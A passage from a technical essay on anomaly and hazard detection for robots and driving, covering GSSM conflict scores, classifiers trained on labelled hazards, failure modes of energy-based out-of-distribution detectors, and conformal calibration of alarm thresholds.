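Here Pr(S > s | X) is the share of ordinary interactions in that context with more room than s. If it is 0.999, the fraction is 0.693/0.0010005, or about 693, and M is about 2.84. For tight gaps, each one-unit increase in M means that about a tenth as many ordinary gaps are as small. M still measures rarity, but unlike a plain energy it has a direction, rising as the gap gets smaller.

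The formula comes from a thought experiment about repetition. Write q for Pr(S > s | X) and imagine n more interactions in the same context. The chance that all of them leave more room than s is qⁿ. Jiao and colleagues interpret this as the probability that the interaction is a conflict of intensity n, meaning the kind that happens once in n times. They then look for the value of n at which "conflict" stops being more likely than "no conflict":

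qⁿ > 1 − qⁿ, so qⁿ > 0.5, so n ln q > ln 0.5

Because q is below one, ln q is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n < ln 0.5 / ln q

The result of this last line is the largest n that qualifies, but Jiao and colleagues' 2025 preprint prints the line with a "greater than" sign and describes the result as the smallest. With q = 0.999, qⁿ is 0.90 for n = 100 and 0.37 for n = 1,000, so the condition holds only up to about n = 693. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, an earlier paper by the same group, states it correctly and calls this value the "maximum possible conflict intensity". The error doesn't change any scores, since M uses only the crossing point, but it changes what M means. A score of 2.84 means that the interaction could be as extreme as one in 693, not that it is at least that extreme.

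### How well GSSM anticipates crashes

The test used recordings from the Second Strategic Highway Research Program, which fitted more than 3,300 American vehicles with cameras and sensors between 2010 and 2013. The version of GSSM behind the main result was trained only on lane changes filmed by drones on German motorways, and it used only the vehicles' motion at each instant. Jiao and colleagues evaluated it on 2,591 dangerous events (110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes) and, for comparison, 3,777 safe periods with other road users from the same recordings.

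GSSM's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.900. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of dangerous events that the alarm catches, so the area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random alarms would score about 0.41 on this mixture of events, and four existing physics-based formulas scored between 0.70 and 0.84. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, GSSM's median warning came 2.6 seconds before the impact or the closest approach. This is useful because drivers typically need 1 to 1.3 seconds to respond to an obstacle. Two of the older formulas warned slightly earlier, at about 2.8 seconds, but less accurately.

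This result is impressive for a model trained without crashes and tested in a different country with different equipment. But the way the test events were labeled and filtered is a reason to discount it a little. The recordings don't identify which road user was involved in each event, so Jiao and colleagues had the competing methods vote, and more versions of GSSM voted than older formulas. A method could vote for a road user only if its risk score for that road user rose when the danger began. The researchers dropped events without sufficient agreement, which removed 2,284 of 4,875, including 172 of the 282 crashes. The remaining events are presumably easier, since the methods' results agreed on where the danger was.

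GSSM's performance also varied by type of event. For this comparison, Jiao and colleagues used a version trained on ordinary American driving, with weather, road conditions and recent motion as context. In rear-end conflicts, a recent formula called the Emergency Index had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.911 against GSSM's 0.858), although GSSM did better when the alarm had to catch most of the events. GSSM did worst on events involving pedestrians, cyclists and animals, of which there were only 31. Averaged over thresholds that caught at least 80% of the dangerous events, it correctly left 93% of safe periods unflagged in rear-end situations but only 38% in this category, though it still beat the older formulas there. Jiao and colleagues suggest that pedestrians and cyclists may be less predictable, or that the training data contained too few of them, and either would be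 a problem for a robot that works among pedestrians.

More ordinary data did not always help. When Jiao and colleagues added lane changes to the training data, detection of lane-change conflicts improved steadily. When they added crossing and turning interactions from urban intersections, detection of such conflicts improved at first and then got worse. It was best with only 10% of the available data.

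### What a known direction can and cannot fix

The same method works for the passing robot. If higher speed means more risk, we can replace Pr(S > s) with the probability of a lower speed, Pr(V < v). Passing at 1.2 m/s then gets an M of 4.3 and standing still gets −1.2, so the robot can wait. Calculating these values requires no recorded accidents.

But someone had to choose the variable and state which direction is dangerous. That takes more work than a plain energy needs, though much less than defining danger completely, as hand-made energy functions for safe control require. It is also not always possible to name one dangerous direction. A robot holding a glass can drop it by gripping too weakly or break it by gripping too hard, so an unusual force in either direction is a bad sign and the ordinary two-sided energy is the better choice. For twenty joint angles, there may be no direction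 anyone could state in advance.

A known direction doesn't help with the blind corner, because M measures closeness relative to what is normal in that context. On a road where everyone follows too closely, the median driver gets an M of 0. Adding context can make this worse. If drivers in fog leave the gap that suits clear weather, a model with fog as an input will count that gap as normal, and the score stays low. GSSM's scores depend on the judgment of the people in its data. On most roads they judge distance fairly well, which I guess is a large part of why GSSM works. There is less reason to trust the habits in a robot's log, particularly when another policy produced it.

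Jiao and colleagues also left anomaly-detection methods out of their comparison, so the results don't show how much of GSSM's success comes from the direction and how much a plain energy would have achieved.

### Learning from labelled hazards

The other way to supply the missing term is to estimate p_hazard from examples. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, do this almost literally. They train a classifier F to tell state-action pairs that led to an unsafe state from pairs drawn from all recorded behavior. They don't contrast unsafe pairs with safe ones, because it is difficult to establish that a pair never leads to harm. With suitable weighting, the ideal classifier is

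F(x) = p_hazard(x) P(hazard) / [p_hazard(x) P(hazard) + p(x)]

and a little algebra recovers the probability they want:

P(hazard | x) = F(x) / (1 − F(x))

An output of 0.2 means a 25% risk. Outputs above 0.5 would give probabilities above one, so F is restricted to the range from 0 to 0.5. The logarithm of the risk is log P(hazard) + log p_hazard(x) − log p(x). The last term, −log p(x), is the density score of all recorded behavior, and the labels add log p_hazard(x). Standing still would no longer be a problem, because it would rarely appear among the examples that led to harm.

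Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots. The unsafe event was falling over for three of them and the head hitting the ground for the humanoid. The classifier ended a training run when the predicted risk of the next step exceeded 0.9, and it also reduced the policy's reward in proportion to risk. For a given number of falls, the policies earned far more reward than those from two earlier methods that also don't learn a model of the world. Compared with a method that does learn one, they did better on the hopper and the humanoid but slightly worse on the other two robots, where the classifier needed more examples of unsafe states before it worked well. The basic drawback of this approach is that the robot has to fall to learn what leads to falling, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so beside a frail person.

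*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses invented scenarios instead of real accidents to train a vision-language model. The model, EMBGuard, takes a picture of a room and a proposed action in words, and judges whether the action is risky. Experts wrote examples for 24 patterns of accident in seven categories, such as fire, cuts and chemical exposure. A language model expanded these into 2,400 scenarios, and an image generator drew the scenes. Automatic filtering left 15,100 labelled pairs of an image and an action, about half of them harmless.

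These pairs contain differences in danger that rarity doesn't reflect. Watering a plant on a windowsill is dangerous if there is a power strip underneath, but otherwise harmless. Moving the power strip out of the way is harmless too. In a log of household chores, watering plants would be far more common than moving power strips, so a plain energy model might well assign higher energy to moving the power strip than to watering the plant above it.

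However, what EMBGuard learned from synthetic images transferred poorly to real photographs. The larger version, with 4 billion parameters, judged 71% of held-out synthetic cases correctly but only 54% of 329 real photographs, in a test where guessing would get about half right. On a balanced sample of those photographs, people got 86% right and EMBGuard got 51%. General-purpose models that had not trained on the synthetic images also did worse on the photographs, so part of the drop must be because the photographs are harder. The photographs showed hazards from the same seven categories as the training data, and hazards outside those categories would presumably be even harder to judge.

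Labels don't automatically prevent false alarms either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the general-purpose models in the comparison, classified 83% of the harmless scenarios as risky. Choi and colleagues designed their harmless pairs partly to reduce such false alarms.

EMBGuard judges actions described in words and doesn't apply directly to motor commands. *WAtcher* scores motor commands, and its hazards occurred when actions were executed in two simulators and on a real robot arm. An automated pipeline altered expert demonstrations, for instance by lowering the target into the table or loosening the grip so that an object slipped. It then executed each altered sequence and labelled it by the contacts, drops and other events that followed. This produced 25,434 labelled sequences, 7,392 of them hazardous. Two human annotators agreed with the labels on about 96% of a random sample.

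The resulting classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and hazardous cases) of 92.1% on a blind test set. In new scenes of the tasks it had trained on, it cut the share of hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success. On the real arm, after further training on 258 sequences that people had checked, it reduced staged hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 trials. These results are much better than EMBGuard's, but the tests were closer to the training data. The results in new scenes of familiar tasks show that the classifier didn't merely memorise its examples, but the tests didn't cover kinds of accident that nobody thought to stage.

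### Labels and ordinary data on the same crashes

Comparing GSSM with these robot classifiers is risky because the tasks and measures are so different. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* more fairly compares GSSM with a network trained on labelled events, using the same 13 measurements of each interaction for both. The labelled data came from 180 conflicts and 129 safe sequences in the 100-Car study, an American project that recorded about two million miles of driving.

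The labels were fairly crude. The method generated pairs of moments and specified which was riskier, without assigning a risk to each one. A moment shortly before an impact is riskier than an earlier one in the same event, a moment from a conflict is riskier than one from normal driving, and reducing the gap makes any moment riskier. The network learned a score that reproduced these orderings, and additional penalties tied the score at moments of impact to a fixed high value.

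The table shows the share of safe sequences left unflagged, averaged over thresholds that catch 90% to 100% of dangerous events. It also shows the longest average warning time at which at least 90% of alarms were correct.

| Test | Measure | GSSM | Trained on labelled events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car events | Safe sequences left unflagged | 83% | 97% |
| 100-Car events | Warning time | 3.5 s | 4.3 s |
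| Crashes from the other American study | Safe sequences left unflagged | 77% | 86% |
| Crashes from the other American study | Warning time | 2.6 s | 6.0 s |

A few hundred labelled sequences were thus enough to beat a model of ordinary driving, even on crashes from a different study. The advantage in safe sequences shrank from 14 points to 9 in the new data. When the alarm had to catch at least 90% of those crashes, both methods had a best precision of about 94%. Both sets of crashes came from human drivers on American roads, so the comparison tests the methods on new recordings more than on new hazards.

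Simulated hazards were a poor substitute for real ones. A network trained only on simulated conflicts left just about 20% of safe sequences unflagged. When real events were scarce, adding simulated ones raised that share from 71% to about 84%, but when real events were plentiful, it made hardly any difference. Robot developers who simulate hazards will probably need some real examples too.

The most encouraging result for learning from safe data came when the same study combined GSSM with two physics formulas. It passed all three through simple curves and added them up, using the labelled events only to fit nine numbers. Most of the knowledge therefore came from ordinary driving, and the scarce labels only determined how to weigh it. The combination scored 96% on the 100-Car events, almost as much as the full network's 97%, although its warnings came later.

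With the log-odds formula, a designer can make a similar compromise for hazards that nobody has recorded, by reserving a share of the hazard distribution for unknown kinds and spreading it evenly. If the passing robot's hazards are 90% of the fast kind and 10% evenly spread, the probability of hazard is 58% at 1.2 m/s and 5% for standing still. The 5% is a hundred times higher than with known hazards alone, so allowing for unknown hazards causes some false alarms. The designer has to judge how large a share to reserve, because known hazards can't determine it.

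## Why unfamiliar inputs can receive low energy

Allowing for unknown hazards helps only if the model gives them high energy. When the passing robot first meets a person lying on the floor, the energy of the state should rise. If the energy falls instead, the robot keeps driving at 0.6 m/s without raising an alarm. This is worse than a false alarm, which stops the robot in front of someone who can report the error.

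An unfamiliar input can receive low energy for two reasons. The model may have learned the wrong density, in which case better training could help. Or the density may be correct but a poor measure of how unfamiliar an input is, in which case more data won't help.

### Foreign images that look more normal than the training data

The best-known failure comes from image models. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reported that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to images from another dataset than to its own data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) describes the usual test, in which a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, fails to identify photographs of house numbers as coming from a different dataset.

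Those were mostly normalised models, which use a density score instead of an energy. Models with an unknown partition function can fail in the same way. A comparison by Liu and colleagues includes IGEBM, an energy-based model trained on CIFAR-10. Given a random pair of one familiar image and one photograph of a house number, IGEBM assigns the house number the higher energy only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The figure is 69% for photographs of celebrities' faces. A normalising flow in the same comparison did better on house numbers (64%) and worse on faces (54%), so a good result on one unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence of a good result on another.

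### Where training leaves the energy free

One source of wrong densities is that the training loss does not constrain the energy in regions with neither data nor negative samples, so the energy there can take any value.

Suppose one of the robot's inputs is a detector for people on the floor, and it read 0 in every record and every negative example. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to this detector keep their random starting values unless the designer adds a penalty that shrinks all weights. When the detector first reads 1, these weights change the energy by an arbitrary amount and are about as likely to lower it as to raise it.

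Extreme values of a familiar input cause similar trouble. Many networks compute functions made of straight segments, so beyond the last bend the energy follows a straight line. If the energy is 12 at 2 m/s, where the negatives end, and falls by 4 for each additional 1 m/s, it drops below a threshold of 6 beyond 3.5 m/s. Similarly, the theory in *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* gives no guarantee for states that the teacher policy never visited, whose scores can overlap with those of familiar states.

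The natural remedy is an ensemble of several models trained from different random starts. The models should agree where data or negatives constrain them and differ elsewhere, so disagreement is a warning. If each of five models independently had an even chance of assigning lower energy to the person on the floor, all five would do so only about once in 32 times. The real figure is probably higher, because similar networks trained on the same data tend to extrapolate in similar ways. Ensembles are still useful, and in the experiments by Fang and colleagues, the penalty for disagreement contributed more than the energy cut-off. Wrongly low energies matter even more when a policy learns to keep its energy low, because training will push it towards the inputs that receive them.

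### A perfect density still depends on the units

Suppose now that the model has learned the passing robot's bell curve exactly. Speeds of 0.4 and 0.8 m/s are equally far from the mean, so both have an energy of 0.04/0.045, or 0.89. Another engineer might record the same passes in seconds per metre, u = 1/v. This preserves all the information, but it moves the fast passes closer together and the slow ones further apart. Density measures how closely the records are packed, so it changes too. For an invertible function f of one variable,

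E_new(f(v)) = E(v) + log |f′(v)|

For f(v) = 1/v, the added term is −2 log v.

| Speed (m/s) | Energy, measured as speed | Energy, measured as seconds per metre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.56 | 10.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 2.72 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 7.64 |

In the new units, 0.4 m/s is stranger than 0.8 m/s. The extremes also switch order, so 0.1 m/s is now stranger than 1.2 m/s. Switching from metres per second to kilometres per hour would not change the order, because it multiplies every speed by the same factor and adds the same constant to every energy.

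Le Lan and Dinh generalize this argument. They propose that an anomaly detector with unlimited data should reach the same decision however the input is encoded, as a perfect classifier would. Densities don't meet this standard. They prove that for almost any continuous, positive scoring of the inputs, even one that ranks them backwards, there is an invertible re-encoding that changes only one coordinate and makes the density equal to that scoring. For example, replacing every speed by its percentile gives all speeds the same energy.

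They also prove that with two or more variables, a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This matters for normalising flows, which transform the data into a bell curve. Even if the transformed data fit that curve perfectly, abnormal inputs need not land in its tails.

One of their examples uses coloured pixels. Nearly all of them are close to black and about one in a thousand is white, but the white ones cover such a small range of colours that their density equals that of the dark ones. A perfect density model therefore accepts the white pixels, which anyone would notice immediately. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the densities match only if it is 1/1001.)

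Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that few engineers would choose an encoding this awkward, but small effects add up. If twenty independent joints each follow the toy speed curve, moving them all at 0.4 m/s is exactly as unusual as moving them all at 0.8 m/s, yet the two energies differ by about 28 when speed is expressed in seconds per metre.

A concurrent analysis, which Le Lan and Dinh discuss, assumes that familiar and foreign inputs never overlap. A perfect model would then give foreign inputs zero density in every encoding, so the analysis concludes instead that estimation errors cause the failures on images. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise makes every input possible. That is true, but a very strange input may have such low density that only an extreme re-encoding could make it look familiar. Their argument therefore seems more worrying for hazards close to ordinary behavior,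 such as passing somewhat too fast, than for completely foreign scenes.

Their preferred remedy is to divide the density by a second density that describes where abnormal inputs are likely to be. Re-encoding the inputs multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, so the ratio doesn't change. The negative logarithm of this ratio is, up to a constant, the sum E(x) + log p_hazard(x) from Bayes' rule. Using the energy alone amounts to assuming that hazards are spread evenly over whatever units the inputs are measured in. Hazards spread evenly over metres per second are not spread evenly over seconds per metre, so an engineer who chooses the units is also guessing how hazards are distributed.

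### The most likely input is not a typical one

Models with many inputs have a further problem. Suppose a model takes 100 independent readings, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its energy is half the sum of their squares:

E(x) = ½ (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀²)

The energy is 0, its lowest possible value, at the centre, where every reading is exactly average. But a squared reading averages 1, so ordinary records have energies of about 50, and 95% of them fall between about 37 and 65. Fewer than one in 10¹⁷ has an energy below 10. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it is so small that records practically never fall there.

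This matters if the robot's software replaces each missing reading with that sensor's average. If all the sensors fail at once, the energy is 0, and the robot's situation appears as normal as possible.

The example also shows how foreign data can look more likely than a model's own data without any estimation error. Readings with the same averages but half the spread have energies of about 12.5. Something similar may have contributed to the results with house numbers, and Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed a test for it. Their typicality test compares an input's energy with the average energy of the data and flags it if the difference is large in either direction:

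|E(x) − average energy| > ε

With ε = 14, this test flags the failed sensors and the data with half the spread. But inputs far from any ordinary record can also have energies of about 50. If one reading is ten standard deviations from its mean and the other 99 are exactly average, the energy is 10²/2 = 50, and the test does not flag the input. The test also does not solve the problem of units, because every input is perfectly typical after the percentile re-encoding.

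As with any joint energy, ordinary variation can also hide a dangerous action. Here the total energy typically varies by about 7, and a pass at 1.2 m/s adds 8. A threshold that stops 5% of ordinary passes would therefore catch only about a quarter of the passes at 1.2 m/s.

### Taking the energy from a classifier

Because density models had proved unreliable, Liu and colleagues took their energy from an ordinary image classifier instead. A classifier produces one raw number, called a logit, for each class, and then converts these numbers into probabilities. With fᵢ(x) as the logit for class i, the energy is

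E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

where T is a scaling constant that they recommend setting to 1.

Suppose a classifier's logits are 11, 1 and 1 for one image and 7, −3 and −3 for another. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the classifier is 99.99% confident in both cases, but the energies are about −11 and −7. Liu and colleagues show a real example, in which a familiar photograph and a house number have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

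Before fine-tuning, the classifier accepted 33% of unfamiliar images. Fine-tuning with a margin loss and a large collection of scraped images reduced this to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for an earlier method that used the same images. Fine-tuning helped less when the classifier had to distinguish 100 classes instead of ten, reducing the share from 74% to 48%.

These were strong results in 2020, but the pair of logit lists above also shows a weakness. As with other conditional energies, each input can have its own arbitrary offset, so the class labels do not determine the energy. Familiar images tend to have low energy because training usually raises their largest logit, but the loss does not require this. Liu and colleagues call their energy provably aligned with the density of the inputs, which is too strong a claim for a classifier trained only on labels. Margin fine-tuning is better justified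 because it penalises the energy itself.

### Directions in which the energy cannot change

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) identified another weakness of the classifier energy. The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies a list of features by a matrix to compute the logits. With 128 features and ten classes, there are at least 118 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit. If an unfamiliar image's features differ from a familiar image's only in these directions, the two images have exactly the same energy, however large the difference. In other directions the energy does change, but sometimes too little to trigger the alarm.

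A robot's network that chooses between left, right and straight on from 128 features has at least 125 such blind directions, along which the features can change without affecting the output. If a person lying down never affected the steering in the training data, the features that represent a person in that position could easily fall along these directions.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by compressing the features with an extra layer and adding a penalty that strengthens the weakest remaining direction. On CIFAR-10, compressing to 96 features and adding the penalty reduced the share of unfamiliar images that one detector accepted from 33.3% to 25.5%. On a set of larger photographs with 100 classes, both together reduced the share from 40.0% to 35.9%, but the penalty alone raised it to 65.9%.

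It's not clear that removing blind directions caused the improvements. With ten features for ten classes, the last layer need not have any blind directions, yet on CIFAR-10 this detector accepted more unfamiliar images than before (37.2%) and classified familiar ones less accurately. The extra layer is also linear, so together with the last layer it still turns 128 features into ten logits, which leaves at least 118 blind directions in the original features. The gains presumably come from how the extra layer and the penalty change what the rest of the network learns.

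### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

Most of these tests used small standard image sets. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tried the methods on photographs of apple leaves. The classifier learned from about 8,500 images to tell healthy leaves from leaves with one of four diseases. Shah then showed it images of cars, textures and flowers.

Without fine-tuning, the energy did little to separate leaves from foreign images. When a leaf was paired at random with a foreign image, the foreign image had the higher energy 78% of the time for textures, 52% for cars and only 40% for flowers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the leaves, the classifier also accepted more than 99% of the cars and flowers. The flower results may contain an error, since Shah gives the older confidence score's result as 0.415 in a table and 0.58 in the text. These add up to almost exactly one, which suggests a reversed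 sign. If the energy has the same error, its figure for flowers would be 60% instead of 40%, which is still poor.

Fine-tuning with 1,600 outlier images raised all three figures to between 94% and 95%, and Shah concludes that this was the strongest practical method. However, adding a sixth class for "other", trained on the same 1,600 images, gave 99.9% or better on every set. Shah excludes this method from the comparison because it requires labelled outliers, but the energy fine-tuning also required knowing which images were outliers. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the outlier data than from the energy.

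The classifier's learned features also helped. Even before fine-tuning, the distance from an image's features to those of the nearest training leaves separated flowers from leaves in 81% of pairs, so the features held some information about the difference that the energy did not reflect. But none of the tests included a leaf with an unknown disease, which is probably the unfamiliar case that matters most in an orchard.

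Outliers of that kind are hard to obtain. In *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) note that outlier data help more when they resemble the real outliers, and that specialised fields often have no suitable collection. They instead make outliers by transforming the training images, for instance by rotating them. A robot developer who copies this idea has to choose the transformations carefully, because mirroring a recorded safe pass just gives another safe pass, whereas replaying it at double speed gives a plausible hazard.

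### Checking which way the energy points

Sometimes the energy separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs well but in the wrong direction. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* shows how this could happen with a policy whose actions follow a bell curve. The joint energy there is half the squared distance between an action and the policy's average action, measured in standard deviations. Summing exp(−E) over all actions gives a partition function proportional to the product of the standard deviations σᵢ. The score, which is the free energy with its sign reversed and a constant dropped, is therefore

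score(s) = Σᵢ log σᵢ(s)

A high score means "familiar" in this method, so a state counts as familiar when the policy's actions there vary widely. In this study, the policy started with a standard deviation of 1 and learned by trial and error, which can widen the spread in states where many different actions work. Training usually has the opposite effect and makes a policy more precise.

In tests on a simulated robot arm with four action variables, the score separated familiar from unfamiliar states. Unfamiliar states clustered near −2.8, mainly because the programmers had set a minimum standard deviation of 0.5, and 4 × log 0.5 is −2.77. Familiar states scored higher, but the gap was smaller when the task was pressing a button, which requires more precision than opening a window.

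A policy that imitates precise demonstrations could easily show the reverse pattern. If its four standard deviations are 0.1 in familiar states and 1 in unfamiliar ones, the familiar states score −9.2 and the unfamiliar ones score 0. The unfamiliar states then have the lower free energy and would pass a risk check.

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found such reversals inside image classifiers. They applied the energy formula to every layer, not just the logits. Some inner layers separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the logits did, but some of those layers gave the unfamiliar images lower energy. For each layer, they report the result for whichever direction worked.

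They also found that no single layer was best for every kind of unfamiliar image. Using the answers to choose the best layer raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 91% to 96% for images very unlike the training data. Without the answers, the best of three ways of combining the layers reached only 89%, less than the logits alone. A designer who wants to use inner features therefore needs some unfamiliar examples to choose the layer and the sign. For the passing robot, the designer could, for example, place a mannequin on the corridor floor and check whether the energy rises or falls.

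## Setting the alarm threshold and turning energy into a probability

A test with a mannequin can show that the energy rises, but not how high it should be before the robot stops. The raw energy value isn't enough to set that threshold, because its zero point is arbitrary, its scale depends on training, and in a conditional model the offset can change with the state. For example, an energy of 8 might be ordinary in a doorway and extreme in an open corridor.

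Ranking actions by energy solves most of this. If an action has a higher energy than 95% of safe actions, that remains true after someone adds 100 to every energy or doubles them all. But ranking doesn't remove an offset that differs between doorways and corridors, because it changes the order.

### A quantile threshold for the passing robot

The simplest rule is to choose what share of safe actions the robot may flag and set the threshold to match. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, so a 5% share puts the passing robot's threshold at an energy of 1.96²/2 = 1.92. The robot then vetoes passes above 0.89 m/s, but also those below 0.31 m/s, which make up half of the false alarms. The threshold of 6 used in earlier examples would flag only about one safe pass in 1,900, and a pass at 1.2 m/s would be vetoed under either threshold.

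Real energies rarely follow a neat curve, so developers set the alarm threshold by sorting the energies of recorded safe actions and taking the 95th percentile. This threshold can be too low if they use the same records for training. Training lowers the energies of those records, so new safe actions tend to have higher energies, and the robot flags more than 5% of them.

Setting the threshold can also go wrong if designers measure the false alarm rate per action when operators care about whole rollouts. If a delivery involves 20 independent passes and the robot flags 5% of safe passes, 64% of harmless deliveries will include at least one false alarm.

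### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration avoids both mistakes. It comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, develop without any assumptions about the model and with few about the data. The version for an alarm has five steps:

1. Train the energy function on one set of safe rollouts and then freeze it.
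2. Run the policy until it has completed N more rollouts without harm.
3. Record the highest energy in each of these rollouts.
4. Sort the N maxima from lowest to highest and take number ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the permitted false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. During use, raise an alarm as soon as the energy exceeds the threshold.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to a surgical robot, using a density score instead of an energy. It uses N = 19 safe rollouts and α = 0.05, so the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19 and the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. With 18 rollouts the rank would still be 19, so no finite threshold would satisfy the rule. A false alarm rate of 1% needs at least 99 safe rollouts, and 0.1% needs at least 999.

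A new safe rollout is guaranteed to raise an alarm with probability at most α. The proof assumes only that the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent rollouts from the same conditions are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker requirement. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) includes the lemma that scores computed from exchangeable data are also exchangeable.

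Put the new rollout's maximum alongside the 19 from calibration. Each of the 20 is equally likely to be the largest. The alarm sounds only if the new one is, which has a probability of 1/20. In general, let k be the rank from step 4. A false alarm requires the new maximum to exceed at least k of the calibration maxima, which leaves it N + 1 − k of the N + 1 possible positions:

P(false alarm) ≤ (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1) = 1 − k/(N + 1) ≤ α

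The last step holds because k is at least (N + 1)(1 − α). Without ties, the rate is also no more than 1/(N + 1) below α, because rounding up to get k lowers the rate by at most that amount.

The proof holds even if the energy is unrelated to hazard. If the model gave each rollout a random number, it would flag about 5% of safe rollouts and about 5% of hazardous ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) makes the same point about random scores and calls the choice of score an important engineering decision.

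The 5% is also an average over all possible calibration sets, and any one set of 19 rollouts could have unusually low maxima. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 maxima fall below the level that 10% of safe rollouts exceed, so about one detector in seven would have an actual false alarm rate above 10%. In Huang and colleagues' main test, the wrist-camera detector raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful rollouts, both in one of the four tasks. Over four training runs with different random seeds, the rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points.

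If a robot scores the state and the action separately and stops when either score is too high, two thresholds calibrated at 5% allow up to 10% false alarms. Calibrating each at 2.5% keeps the total within 5%. If the robot stops only when both scores are too high, thresholds calibrated at 5% still keep false alarms within 5%. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) prove this bound in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* for a detector that raises an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain. However, requiring both scores to be high misses hazards that raise only one.

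### Thresholds that change during a task

Suppose the robot's energy averages 1 in the corridor and 4 in a doorway. A constant threshold must be higher than the peaks in the doorway, so it might be 6. An energy of 5 in the corridor would then raise no alarm.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, address this with a time-varying band. They split the calibration rollouts into two groups and use one group to compute the mean score μₜ at each time step. For each rollout j in the other group, they find the largest excess over that mean:

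Dⱼ = max over t of (Eₜ − μₜ)/sₜ

Here sₜ is a width that the designer can hold constant or increase at steps where safe scores vary more. If h is the conformal threshold for the values Dⱼ, the alarm threshold at time t is μₜ + h·sₜ. (Xu and colleagues print the difference in reverse order, which would measure how far a score falls below the mean.) Each rollout again gives one number, so the earlier proof still applies. With sₜ = 1 and h = 2, the thresholds are 3 in the corridor and 6 in the doorway, so an energy of 5 in the corridor now raises an alarm.

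However, a band depends on timing. If the robot waits for someone and reaches the doorway ten seconds late, the alarm compares doorway energies with the corridor threshold. Römer and colleagues cite irregular timing as one reason their bands raised more false alarms than a constant threshold.

Splitting the rollouts also leaves fewer for setting the width. In their tests on real robots, Xu and colleagues set it with between 12 and 23 rollouts, for a target false alarm rate of 5%. Five of the eight configurations had fewer than the 19 rollouts that a strict 5% guarantee needs. With 12 rollouts, even the highest possible threshold guarantees only a rate of at most 1/13, or 7.7%. Römer and colleagues used ten rollouts for each real-world task and averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%, but ten rollouts can support only the 10% target. They also trained on the same rollouts, though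 they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate ones. It is therefore worth checking the number of calibration rollouts when a paper claims a guaranteed false alarm rate.

A cruder alternative takes a separate quantile at each time step, which provides no bound for the whole rollout. Römer and colleagues found that this method flagged 35% of successful rollouts, compared with 13% for a constant conformal threshold, but it also caught 91% of failures instead of 59%.

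### Misses and averages

Conformal calibration on safe data bounds the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed hazards. If the robot cuts a blind corner in every calibration rollout, doing so again will not trigger an alarm.

The same argument can bound misses if developers have recorded hazards. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) describes a warning system that limits the share of dangerous situations it fails to flag. For example, with 19 hazardous rollouts, a threshold just below the lowest maximum energy among them would miss a new hazard with probability at most 5%. But this guarantee holds only for hazards exchangeable with the recorded ones, and the threshold could be so low that most safe rollouts also raise an alarm.

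The false alarm rate is also an average over situations. If 90% of rollouts stay in open corridors and 10% go through doorways, false alarm rates of 0.5% in corridors and 45.5% in doorways average 5%. A robot that stops in nearly half of all doorways would be useless in some buildings. Calibrating separately for corridors and doorways fixes this and removes any offset between the two. But each group needs at least 19 rollouts of its own, so developers can calibrate only a modest number of groups separately.

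### When the data change

The guarantee assumes that new rollouts resemble those used for calibration. Xu and colleagues tested detectors when this assumption fails, using robots that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. They calibrated the detectors in the original setting, then crumpled the towel or used one of a new colour. Most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every rollout, including the successful ones. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable, because successful runs in the new settings were often slow or jerky. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but someone had to collect those runs first. In simulation, though, the old thresholds still worked well after a bump to the camera.

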